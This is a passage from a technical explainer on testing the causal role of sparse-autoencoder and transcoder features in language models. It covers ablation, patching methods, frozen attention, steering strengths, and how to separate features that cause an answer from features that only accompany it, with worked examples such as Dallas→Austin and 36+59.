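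Reporting the completeness and replacement scores of the pinned subgraph would at least show how much is missing. Ameisen and colleagues also propose comparing a family of similar prompts and excluding the features that are active on all of them, which would replace a personal judgment with a rule. However, their experiment with "during" suggests that this rule would fail to exclude some routine features. If a different narrow feature represents "this is a math problem" on each prompt, none of these features will be active on all the prompts.

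## Changing a feature's value to test its causal role

The labels and groups in a diagram are hypotheses about what the model computes. To test them, a researcher changes the values of the pinned features while the model runs and checks whether the later features and the output respond as the diagram predicts. In Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer, the researcher specifies each change by layer, token position, feature number and new value. The software returns the new logits and activations of the other features.

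### Five kinds of change

| Intervention | New value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 0 | Does the output depend on this feature being active? |
| Ablation to an average | The feature's mean over a dataset | Does the output depend on how this prompt differs from typical ones? |
| Clamping to a chosen value | Any number | How does the output vary with the feature? |
| Reversing the sign | Minus the original value | What happens if the feature pushes the other way? |
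| Swapping | The value from another prompt | Does the feature carry the difference between the two prompts? |

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4.0 on the Dallas prompt and each unit adds 0.5 to the "Austin" logit, so the feature contributes 2.0. Setting the activation to zero removes 2.0. If its average over questions about capitals is 0.2, setting it to that average removes 1.9, almost the same amount, because the feature is rarely active. For a capitals feature, which is active on all such questions, the two ablations differ greatly. Reversing the sign of the Texas feature's activation changes its contribution from 2.0 to −2.0, so the logit falls by 4.0. Swapping in values from the same question about Oakland would switch the Texas feature off and California features on.

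Multiplying a feature's activation by a factor $M$ changes its contribution by $(M-1)$ times the original amount. A factor of −1 therefore has twice the direct effect of ablation to zero, and a factor of −4 has five times the effect. Papers don't always distinguish ablation from multiplication by a negative factor. Hanna and colleagues, for example, describe Texas features as "ablated" when they multiplied them by −4, so readers need to check the factor before comparing two results.

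### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a feature tests whether it is necessary for an answer, meaning that the model no longer gives the answer without it. Swapping the feature into a run that lacks it tests whether it is sufficient to produce the answer. A feature can pass either test and fail the other. If the model needs both a Texas feature and a capitals feature to produce "Austin", each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. If either of two Texas features is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

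Whether features are sufficient to produce an output also depends on the rest of the prompt. Adding California features to the Dallas prompt can produce "Sacramento" because that prompt is already about a state capital, but adding them to a sentence about food probably wouldn't.

Lin demonstrates both kinds of test on the Dallas prompt in Neuronpedia's interface. When he suppresses the "capital" group, the model answers "Texas". When he suppresses the "Texas" group instead, it answers "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature gives "Sacramento".

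The wrong answers are more informative than the loss of "Austin", because enough damage almost anywhere in the model would remove the right answer. Without the "capital" features the model still names the right state, and without the "Texas" features it still names a state capital. We would expect this if the model finds the state and looks up its capital in separate steps, although the diagram doesn't explain why it chose New York. Lin considers these results strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

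Ameisen and colleagues warn against treating necessity as the only standard. Their graphs often contain several mechanisms that contribute to an answer in parallel, and the model can give the answer without one of them even if it normally uses them all.

### Changing the feature and nothing else

Editing an SAE feature can change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the feature. If a researcher encodes the model's activations, edits one feature and decodes the result, the decoded activations also lack whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 5.0 in the original model, 4.2 after encoding and decoding with no edit, and 3.9 when one feature is also set to zero. The feature's effect is the drop from 4.2 to 3.9, or 0.3. Comparing the edited run with the original model would give 1.1, of which 0.8 comes from reconstruction error.

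*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tests a general-purpose attribution method on SAE features, avoids this problem by measuring every effect relative to the unedited reconstruction. Another solution is to keep the error term, start from the original activations, and add only the change in the feature's contribution.

The researcher also has to choose which token positions to change. The SHAP experiments steer every token, although the attribution scores being tested cover only the last one, so an effect could come from positions outside the scores. Hanna and colleagues change the Texas features only at the token "Dallas", where they found them. In another experiment, they suppress Spanish features at every position except the marker that opens the text, because the choice of language affects every word the model writes. Gemma-2 2B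 normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the Spanish features set to −2 times their original values, it writes "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changes but the sport stays the same, as expected if the model represents them separately.

The sign of a feature's direction also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches the directions an SAE has learned to the known features of artificial data by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so a direction and its exact opposite count as equally good matches. The first version of the steering code pushed every matched direction towards positive values, which is the wrong way for an opposite match. The corrected version requires the sign as an explicit input.

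The same paper measures how specific an ablation is. It uses inputs with only one known feature active and sets the matching SAE feature to zero. It then divides the fall in the target by the average change in the other features. If the target falls by 0.9 and the others change by 0.03 on average, the ratio is 30. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed its target about as much as it changed the other features on average. In a language model the true features are unknown, so a researcher has to decide in advance which features and outputs should stay the same.

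### Why adding a feature at every layer counts it twice

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to several layers, so an edge from it in the attribution graph sums the effects of all its writes before the target. Changing just one write would test only part of the edge.

The alternative, adding the feature's decoder vector at every layer as the model runs, can count the feature's effect twice. In the original model, a signal in one layer may cause the same signal in the next. The CLT learns to write both signals, but the original model's MLPs will still produce the second in response to the first.

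For example, suppose a signal of size 1 appears in the MLP output at layer 2, and each MLP from layer 3 to layer 5 copies the output of the one before. All four outputs are 1, so together they add 4 to the residual stream. A CLT feature in layer 1 reproduces this by writing 1 to each of the four layers. Suppose a researcher adds these four vectors during a run in which the signal is absent. Layer 2 outputs 1. Layer 3 copies that 1 and has another 1 added to it, so it outputs 2. Layer 4 outputs 3 and layer 5 outputs 4, for a total of 10 instead of 4.

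Birardi and Paulo add scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at the layers after the feature, so their state-capital swaps may include some double counting. This wouldn't explain why labeled groups did so much better than random features, which they added in the same way, but it makes their steering strengths hard to compare with other people's.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by fixing the MLP outputs in advance:

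1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers for the intervention.
3. Calculate a new MLP output for each layer in the range. If the recorded output at layer $\ell$ is $y_\ell$, the feature's activation is $a$ and its decoder vector for that layer is $d_\ell$, the new output is

$$y'_\ell = y_\ell + (M-1)\,a\,d_\ell.$$

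4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and let the model compute everything after the last layer in the range.

In the copying example, where the feature starts at zero, the researcher would instead add a chosen activation times $d_\ell$. Each of the four outputs becomes 1 and stays there, which gives the correct total of 4.

The drawback is that the intervention also blocks some of its own effects. Suppose a researcher changes a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5. This changes the input to a layer-3 feature, whose activation may rise or fall. But the MLP outputs at layers 3 to 5 are fixed, so the change in the layer-3 feature's activation can't affect them.

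The range must therefore be long enough to include most of what the feature writes and short enough to let later features respond. On the acronym prompt, "Analytics" works mostly through groups in layer 13 and above, such as "say _A" and "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues expected that extending the range from layer 1 would increase the effect of suppressing "Analytics" until it levelled off before layer 13. Extending the range further should weaken the effect, because the range would begin to cover the layers that "Analytics" works through.

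There is no standard rule for choosing the range of layers. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature to check their influence scores, they used the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they describe as arbitrary. In their case studies, they usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable when looking for a mechanism, but it makes a failed prediction less likely to appear. An attribution graph predicts each feature's effect at each layer, which is much more detailed than predicting that some range of layers will produce a change in the right direction.

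### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond:

1. Change the feature at the start of the range.
2. Compute the features in the next layer from the altered residual stream.
3. Use their new activations to reconstruct that layer's MLP output, then move to the next layer and repeat.
4. At the end of the range, insert the resulting residual stream into the original model and continue the run.

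If the layer-1 feature switches on a layer-3 feature, what the layer-3 feature writes now reaches layers 4 and 5. The method therefore captures the layer-1 feature's whole effect, at least according to the replacement model. But each round of encoding and decoding introduces errors that carry into later rounds. When many features inside the range have changed, it is also harder to tell which edge a result supports.

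Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph. Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default, but it also offers constrained patching and a version limited to direct effects. Two researchers can therefore change the same feature by the same factor and get different results, so a report of an intervention needs to include the patching method and layer range.

### What frozen attention guarantees

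Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns frozen during these experiments, which makes a direct edge almost impossible to disprove.

With attention and normalization fixed, multiplying source $s$ by $M$ changes the direct part of target $t$'s input by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the same weight that defined the edge in the first place. In the earlier example, a Texas feature supplied 2.0 of the 3.0 units of input to a feature promoting "Austin". Reversing the Texas feature lowers that input by 4.0, to −1.0, and the promoting feature switches off. No experiment was needed to find this out. The result is certain if the layer range ends at the target's own layer. If the range ends earlier, the MLPs in between can respond and add something the graph didn't predict, so the result is only nearly certain.

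Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, so the informative test is whether C and the token's logit also fall. That depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change, which the graph could represent incorrectly.

On the acronym prompt, reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for writing its initial, which was almost guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues also found that suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". This result is more informative, although direct edges from those words might account for part of it.

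Predicting what an intervention will leave unchanged is also useful. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from Michael Jordan to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the group of features on either path had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a much smaller effect on the other group, as we would expect from parallel paths.

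Freezing attention also hides real effects. If "National" contributes to the acronym mainly by directing attention, suppressing its features with attention frozen would have little effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word.

Attribution graphs for multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traces "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three features active on correct answers play a crucial role. Ameisen and colleagues think these features probably affect where the model attends, but they don't know much about the details. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution graphs to cover this kind of effect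 by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

Birardi and Paulo left attention free to change when they swapped state capitals. They argue that their successes are therefore stronger evidence than successes with attention frozen, where the method forces some of the effects. Freezing attention isolates particular edges in a graph, whereas leaving it free shows what the model does when the feature changes. A finding that holds under both conditions is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

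### From Austin to Sacramento

Hanna and colleagues intervened on features to test whether Gemma-2 2B works out "Texas" before answering "Austin". Their graph for the Dallas prompt contained a group of Texas features, and their graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" contained a group of California features. They then ran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features at "Dallas" multiplied by −4 and the California features set to 10 times their original values. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, and chose this range because it is late enough for all the features to have an effect.

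| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | at most 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | at most 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The upper limits are needed because Hanna and colleagues list only the top five tokens in each case. Before the intervention, "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento". Afterwards, "Sacramento" was 3.5 times as likely as "Austin". The difference between their logits therefore shifted by at least 3.7.

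The new answer is the capital of California, not just any word related to California, so the intervention changed the state without changing the request for a capital. The probability of "not" stayed the same and that of "the" fell only slightly, which suggests the intervention didn't disrupt the model's predictions in general. This is good evidence that the model has a representation of the state that it can use to find the capital.

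The evidence about how the model normally reaches "Austin" is weaker. A factor of −4 changes the Texas features' contribution five times as much as removing them would, so the experiment doesn't show that "Austin" would lose its lead if the features were only removed. Constrained patching may be one reason for the large factor. If an early Texas feature also writes to layers below 16, the intervention leaves those writes in place, and the later layers still receive some information about Texas.

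The researchers also made both changes at once, so their probabilities don't separate the effect of removing Texas from that of adding California. In Lin's experiments, suppressing Texas alone gave "Albany", so the California features probably select "Sacramento". But at 10 times their original strength, those features might promote "Sacramento" directly, without any lookup of a capital. Making the same change on a prompt that asks for the state's governor or largest city could test this. If the model still answered "Sacramento", the intervention would be inserting an answer and not just a state.

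The paper doesn't specify which prompt supplies the California features' "original" values. They presumably come from the Oakland prompt, because the features are probably inactive on the Dallas prompt, and multiplying zero by 10 would leave them at zero. The paper also words the Dallas prompt in two ways: "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the text, and "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in the heading above the probabilities. The probabilities seem to belong to the first version, since "not" follows "is" more naturally than it follows "in".

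### The wrong answers to 36 + 59

Arithmetic allows more precise predictions. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed "6 + 9" features, which promote sums ending in 5. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 feed features for sums of about 92. Together, the two paths give 95.

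The researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the last-digit features on either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the opposite. Together, these results support the division into two paths much better than either would alone. If an intervention damaged the model's arithmetic in general, we would expect both paths to suffer each time.

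The model's answers also partly fit the division. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, as it should be if the size path was working. Using the remaining 9 twice would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same rule doesn't explain the result of suppressing "ends in 9". The model then answered 91, while using the 6 twice would give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

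Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about such numerology, and a rough calculation supports them. If all nine wrong last digits were equally likely, the rule would get at least one of two cases right by luck $1 - (8/9)^2 = 21\%$ of the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model carries the last digit and the approximate size separately, but it doesn't show how the model chooses a last digit when one input is missing. The intervention also does more than remove an input, because reversing the "ends in 6" features pushes the model away from 6, which may favor some other digit.

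Suppressing features later in the last-digit path made the model's output less certain. When the researchers reversed the "6 + 9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely, perhaps because the model was then relying on the features for sums of about 92.

### Why an intervention may have no effect

An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, because other features may carry the same information. Suppose "Austin" leads its only rival by 3 logits, and four Texas features each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing one feature lowers the lead to 2 and the probability of "Austin" from 95% to 88%. A researcher who looked only at the top answer would see no change. Removing all four puts "Austin" 1 logit behind its rival and lowers its probability to 27%.

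Another possibility is that other features compensate. Suppose there is only one Texas feature, which contributes 2.0 to the "Austin" logit and suppresses a backup feature. The backup receives +2 from "Dallas" and −3 from the Texas feature, so it is normally inactive. Removing the Texas feature raises the backup's input from −1 to 2, which switches it on. If the backup adds 1.5 to the "Austin" logit, the ablation lowers that logit by only 0.5.

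Redundancy and compensation require different follow-up experiments. Redundant features are already active on the prompt, so a researcher can find them in the graph and ablate them as a group. A compensating feature becomes more active only after the ablation and may have no node in the original graph, so the researcher has to find it by comparing activations before and after the ablation. Clamping it to its pre-ablation value then reveals the effect it was masking.

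Chen and colleagues replaced the active features in their cross-layer transcoders one at a time, and more than 90% of the replacements had no effect. They think redundancy and compensation explain this result.

Redundancy usually makes an effect smaller but rarely makes it exactly zero, so some of these zeros may come from the choice of replacement values instead. If those values came from a contrasting prompt, as is usual for this type of patching, every feature with the same activation on both prompts would score exactly zero. This would include every feature on the tokens before the prompts first differ.

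That explanation can't be complete, however. Chen and colleagues used Feature Attribution Patching to choose features for their Gemma circuits for indirect object identification. When they increased the circuits from 200 to 800 features, the KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.52 to 0.15. Only about 185 features per prompt had an effect individually, so more than 600 of the 800 had none, but many of those must have mattered in combination. When features were instead ranked by their individual effects, most of the 600 added were tied at zero, and the divergence fell only from 0.76 to 0.64.

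Some of the redundancy may come from the transcoder rather than the model. In Chen and colleagues' example, the Llama features for "Jacob" and for tokens starting with "J" have overlapping effects. They suggest that the "Jacob" feature may be a backup that the transcoder created while learning to reconstruct the model's activations. It may instead provide a shortcut that makes the "J" feature less important when the name is Jacob.

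A group can also be too small to have a visible effect. Reversing the "say _A" group barely changed the "DAG" logit, but multiplying it by −5 did. The group has only one feature, which acts on the logit indirectly. If this feature and each of the six in "say D_" added 0.3 to the logit, reversing all six "say D_" features would lower the logit by 3.6. Reversing the single "say _A" feature would lower it by only 0.6, and multiplying that feature by −5 would lower it by 1.8.

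Birardi and Paulo could rarely steer the model to name the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. They think this is because the model gives these capitals low logits even without steering, often too low to be its top answer to a direct question. Steering the Nevada features may therefore fail to produce "Carson City" even if those features work as expected.

### Steering in both directions

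Because of these false negatives, some researchers prefer steering to ablation. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the SAE features behind the personas that the chat model Gemma-3-4B adopts. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior they knew it was tied to. They give two reasons. The SAE often splits one concept across several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model also reads the same information at several tokens, so if a feature is ablated at one position, the model can recover the information from another.

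They therefore steered each feature up and down at every token position:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, m_f\, d_f.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $m_f$ is the feature's highest activation in their data, $d_f$ is its decoder direction, and $\alpha$ is 2 or −2. They used 12 prompts and generated three responses per prompt for each value of $\alpha$, one at temperature 0 and two at temperature 1. A language model then described each feature's effect based on the resulting 72 responses.

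The four Texas features show why steering a feature can change the answer when ablating it doesn't. Removing one of them lowered the lead of "Austin" from 3 to 2. Multiplying the same feature by −4 changes its contribution from 1 to −4, so the lead becomes −2 and the rival wins, even though the other three features are untouched. Steering therefore shows that the feature can control the answer, but not that it is necessary, and "Austin" does still win without it.

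Steering a feature both up and down can reveal effects that steering in one direction would miss. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that makes stories and role-play more literary when steered up. When they steer it down, the model often drops the character and returns to its usual assistant voice, starting with a preamble about the task. Someone who had only steered it up might have labeled it "literary style" and missed its connection with how fully the model plays a character.

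### How strong is too strong?

The factors in these experiments vary widely:

| Experiment | Model | Suppressed features | Added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | 18-layer model | −1, and −5 for "say _A" | none |
| 36 + 59 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | −1 | none |
| Spanish to English | Gemma-2 2B | −2 | none |
| Texas to California | Gemma-2 2B | −4 | 10 |
| State capitals | Gemma-2 2B | −2 | 20, then a search |

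The last row, from Birardi and Paulo, uses a different scale. They add a multiple of the feature's original contribution to the existing contribution, so a multiple of −2 leaves it at −1 times its original value.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of factors as somewhat ad hoc. They often had to clamp features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's prediction. When they added features from another prompt, they often used activations well above the features' typical ones. They suspect they needed such strong interventions because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly. This is plausible, since the rest may lie in error nodes, features that nobody pinned, attention patterns, or layers outside the chosen range. A larger change to the known features can compensate for the parts that the researcher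 can't change.

The objection is that a large change to a feature's value may take the model outside its normal range, where its behavior is weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. Feature activations are never negative in normal use, so every negative factor produces a value that the dictionary never would. Danilov and colleagues add or subtract twice the highest activation they observed. They acknowledge that this is outside the model's normal distribution, and at that strength even random directions often have consistent effects.

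A large enough change can also affect features the researcher didn't touch. Each layer works on a normalized copy of the residual stream. If the stream has length 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it, the new length is 141. Unless the normalization is frozen, dividing by this larger number shrinks everything else in the copy by 29%. Part of the result could come from weakening all the other features, regardless of what the added vector represents.

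Needing a large factor to change the answer isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 5 logits, and each unit of steering strength reduces the lead by 0.5. The logit difference changes linearly, but the probabilities barely change at first. Then, between strengths of 8 and 12, the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Austin" rises from 27% to 73%.

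Birardi and Paulo saw such a sharp onset and used it in their search. When a strength of 20 failed, they tried a series of widely spaced strengths. If none of those worked, they found the interval where the KL divergence from the unsteered output rose fastest and narrowed it down in six more steps. This search finds a working strength efficiently, but it reveals little about what happens at ordinary activations.

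A researcher can measure the logit difference at several feature values, including zero (ablation) and values the feature reaches naturally on other prompts. If small changes move the logits in the predicted direction, a large scaling factor is probably just amplifying a real effect. If the logits don't move until the feature is far beyond its usual range, the effect may exist only at those extreme values.

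Danilov and colleagues similarly steered the features that seemed to switch the model between its assistant voice and a character. They used strengths of a quarter and a half of the selected features' average peak activation, and measured how far the model's internal state moved from one voice towards the other. Most of the features that make text more literary moved it towards the character when steered up and towards the assistant when steered down, and the results held at both strengths. But one assistant-related feature's response did not change linearly with strength, which made it hard to interpret.

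## Telling causal features from features that only accompany the answer

A feature can be active every time a model gives a certain answer without helping to produce it. A researcher might mistakenly include such a feature in a circuit, or might find a feature that does help and label it wrongly. Ablation can reveal the first mistake but not the second, because removing a feature that helps changes the answer whatever its label. To check the label, the researcher has to change the prompt or the feature's strength and see whether the model responds as it should if the label is right.

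### How a feature can track an answer without causing it

In the Dallas prompt, the word "Dallas" may activate features for American football as well as features for Texas. The football features then accompany the answer "Austin" only because "Dallas" leads to both. A researcher who ranks features by activation will keep the football features if they are strongly active.

Other features may be by-products of an answer the model has already computed. Once the late layers favor "Austin", they may also activate a feature that helps predict the comma and the word "Texas" that often follow. This feature peaks just before "Austin" in the texts that activate it most strongly, so a researcher who labels features from such texts could easily mislabel it "say Austin".

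Some features are active whatever the answer is, such as a geography feature when every test prompt is about geography. They rank highly by activation, and a researcher may pin them because their labels fit. But the researcher can't tell from activations on these prompts whether the features contribute to the answer.

A feature may also detect a concept correctly but matter only for later tokens. The Austin representation at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" is probably an example. Of the features that only accompany the answer, this kind is the easiest to pin by mistake when choosing by label, because its label is correct and may look like exactly what the circuit needs.

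Ranking features by influence should remove many that only accompany the answer, since their paths to the output are weak. A researcher can still mistake such a feature for a cause when choosing among the remaining nodes by label, or when finding features with a method that doesn't take the output into account.

### Two features that are both active before "Austin"

In an invented example, a model answers "Austin" to 50 questions about the capital of the state containing some Texan city. Two features are active on all 50 questions. One seems to represent Texas and the other cowboys. Both predict the answer perfectly, but the cowboy feature has the higher activation, so ranking by activation puts it first.

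The researcher ablates each feature and measures how much the answer's lead over the runner-up falls, in logits. They then repeat this on prompts where Texas, cowboys and "Austin" come apart:

| Prompt | Answer | Texas activation | Fall in lead | Cowboy activation | Fall in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| The largest city in the state containing Dallas is | Houston | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
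| In the 1997 spy comedy, Mike Myers plays an agent named | Austin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The capital of the state where cowboys work near Jackson Hole is | Cheyenne | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Ablating the Texas feature lowers the lead by 2.0, while ablating the cowboy feature lowers it by 0.1. If ablating other equally active features changes the lead by up to 0.2, the drop of 0.1 is no evidence that the cowboy feature contributes to the answer. Other cowboy features might be compensating for the ablated one, so the researcher should also ablate them all together before setting them aside.

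The other prompts test whether "Texas" is the right label for the feature. If it were a "say Austin" feature, it would be active on the question about the film and would not support "Houston". Its behavior fits "Texas" much better. The first prompt alone couldn't have distinguished the two labels, because we would expect ablation to weaken "Austin" under either one.

Strong steering could have made the cowboy feature appear to have a real effect, even though it normally contributes almost nothing to the lead. If its effect is linear, each unit of activation adds about 0.017 to the lead, so raising its activation from 6 to 60 would add about 0.9.

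### Readable features in untrained models

A good label is weak evidence of a causal role, because even an untrained model can yield features with good labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens really activated the feature.

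In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control condition that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for a particular word, which is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features became more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way.

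So the result is a criticism of the scores, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim it proves that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A commenter in the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says other interpretability researchers responded similarly, accepting the results but attributing them partly to how explanations were scored. The commenter also finds it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the text rather than of the model. This is a serious possibility for circuits, since a feature for "Dallas" could get an excellent score merely because "Dallas" is in the text, whatever the model does with it.

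In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model intact and randomized part of the SAE. In one version, every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

They also did as well on a causal test, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. The test checks whether changing selected features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The SAEs had 32 times as many features as the model's vector has dimensions, so even nearly random directions may offer enough combinations to control a fact. A successful intervention therefore shows that a set of directions carries information the model can use, but not that each feature is a unit of the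 model's own computation.

### Close matches that never fire

With artificial data, researchers can compare a dictionary with features they already know. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests whether the features that an SAE recovers behave as expected. Its toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The paper counts a known feature as recovered if an SAE feature matches it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. It then ablates the matching SAE feature on 500 inputs that contain only the known feature.

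| Active SAE features per input | Recovered | Recovered but never active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The two silent features in the better SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999, so a stricter cutoff would not have excluded them.

The repeated run gives a rate of 3 in 18, or 17%, for the worse SAE. The paper's abstract gives 77%, which is misleading because it comes from an earlier run and counts 17 silent features among all 22 best matches, including those below the cutoff. In an earlier comparison, SAEs with this setting had recovered only about 11% of the features on average, so most of the 17 probably weren't recoveries.

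All five silent features in the table are silent because they point opposite to a direction the SAE learned. The toy model stores some pairs of features along one line, with one feature pointing each way. The SAE learns a single direction for the pair, but its activations can't be negative, so it is active for only one of them. If the comparison ignores sign, both features still appear to match that direction almost perfectly.

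Ablating a silent feature has no effect because its activation is already zero, but steering with it can still work. For one such pair, pushing the SAE feature in the negative direction changed the intended output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. So successful steering doesn't show that a feature normally takes part in a computation, or even that it is ever active when the concept is present.

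This error is unlikely in an attribution graph, which contains only active features, but researchers can make it when they look for a concept by comparing directions. The audit also tried this on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower cutoff of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the matching features was silent. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

For the seven that passed in GPT-2, ablation typically changed tokens related to the concept only 1.6 times as much as tokens related to other concepts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 5.3, so the median effect may not have been specific to the concept. One SAE feature was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

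### Selecting features by what they do to the output

Since activations and labels can mislead, a researcher can instead select features by their measured effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each SAE feature two scores. They start with $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, the input score is the share of $T$ that is also in $\ell$:

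$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether steering the feature makes any of the tokens in $\ell$ more likely:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from $\ell$, $r$ is its rank among all next tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Arad and colleagues use a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and a large steering factor. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from near zero to 0.8 and makes it the top token, the output score is about 0.8.

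Two features of Gemma-2 2B show the difference. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it moderately produces fluent sentences that mention hair.

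In samples from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores mainly in the last third. A researcher who chooses features by the words that activate them is therefore likely to choose ones that don't promote those words.

Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of intended tokens per generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both count tokens from $\ell$.

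A separate benchmark for steering, AxBench, gives a fairer comparison. It rates whether a text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction:

| Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as the benchmark's creators reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

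Arad and colleagues describe a gain of two to three times over the original report's results. Their own results without selection were already higher than those, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the automated ratings are unstable. Compared with their own results without selection, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

The output score helps find features that directly promote a token, but a low score doesn't show that a feature only accompanies the answer. A Texas feature in the middle of the Dallas circuit would work by activating features that promote "Austin". On a neutral prompt that doesn't ask for a capital, it might promote nothing recognizable and have a low output score. Features in the middle layers generally had low scores of both kinds, and many of them may be intermediate steps like this.

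*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using more top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering with any of the ranking methods tested. Beyond a certain number, features with little or negative effect outweighed the helpful ones.

### Causal features with the wrong name

A feature that passes every ablation test can still have a misleading label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added its decoder direction to the residual stream at different strengths and asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" The table shows how often its answers contained a disclaimer, with 96 answers at each strength:

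| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

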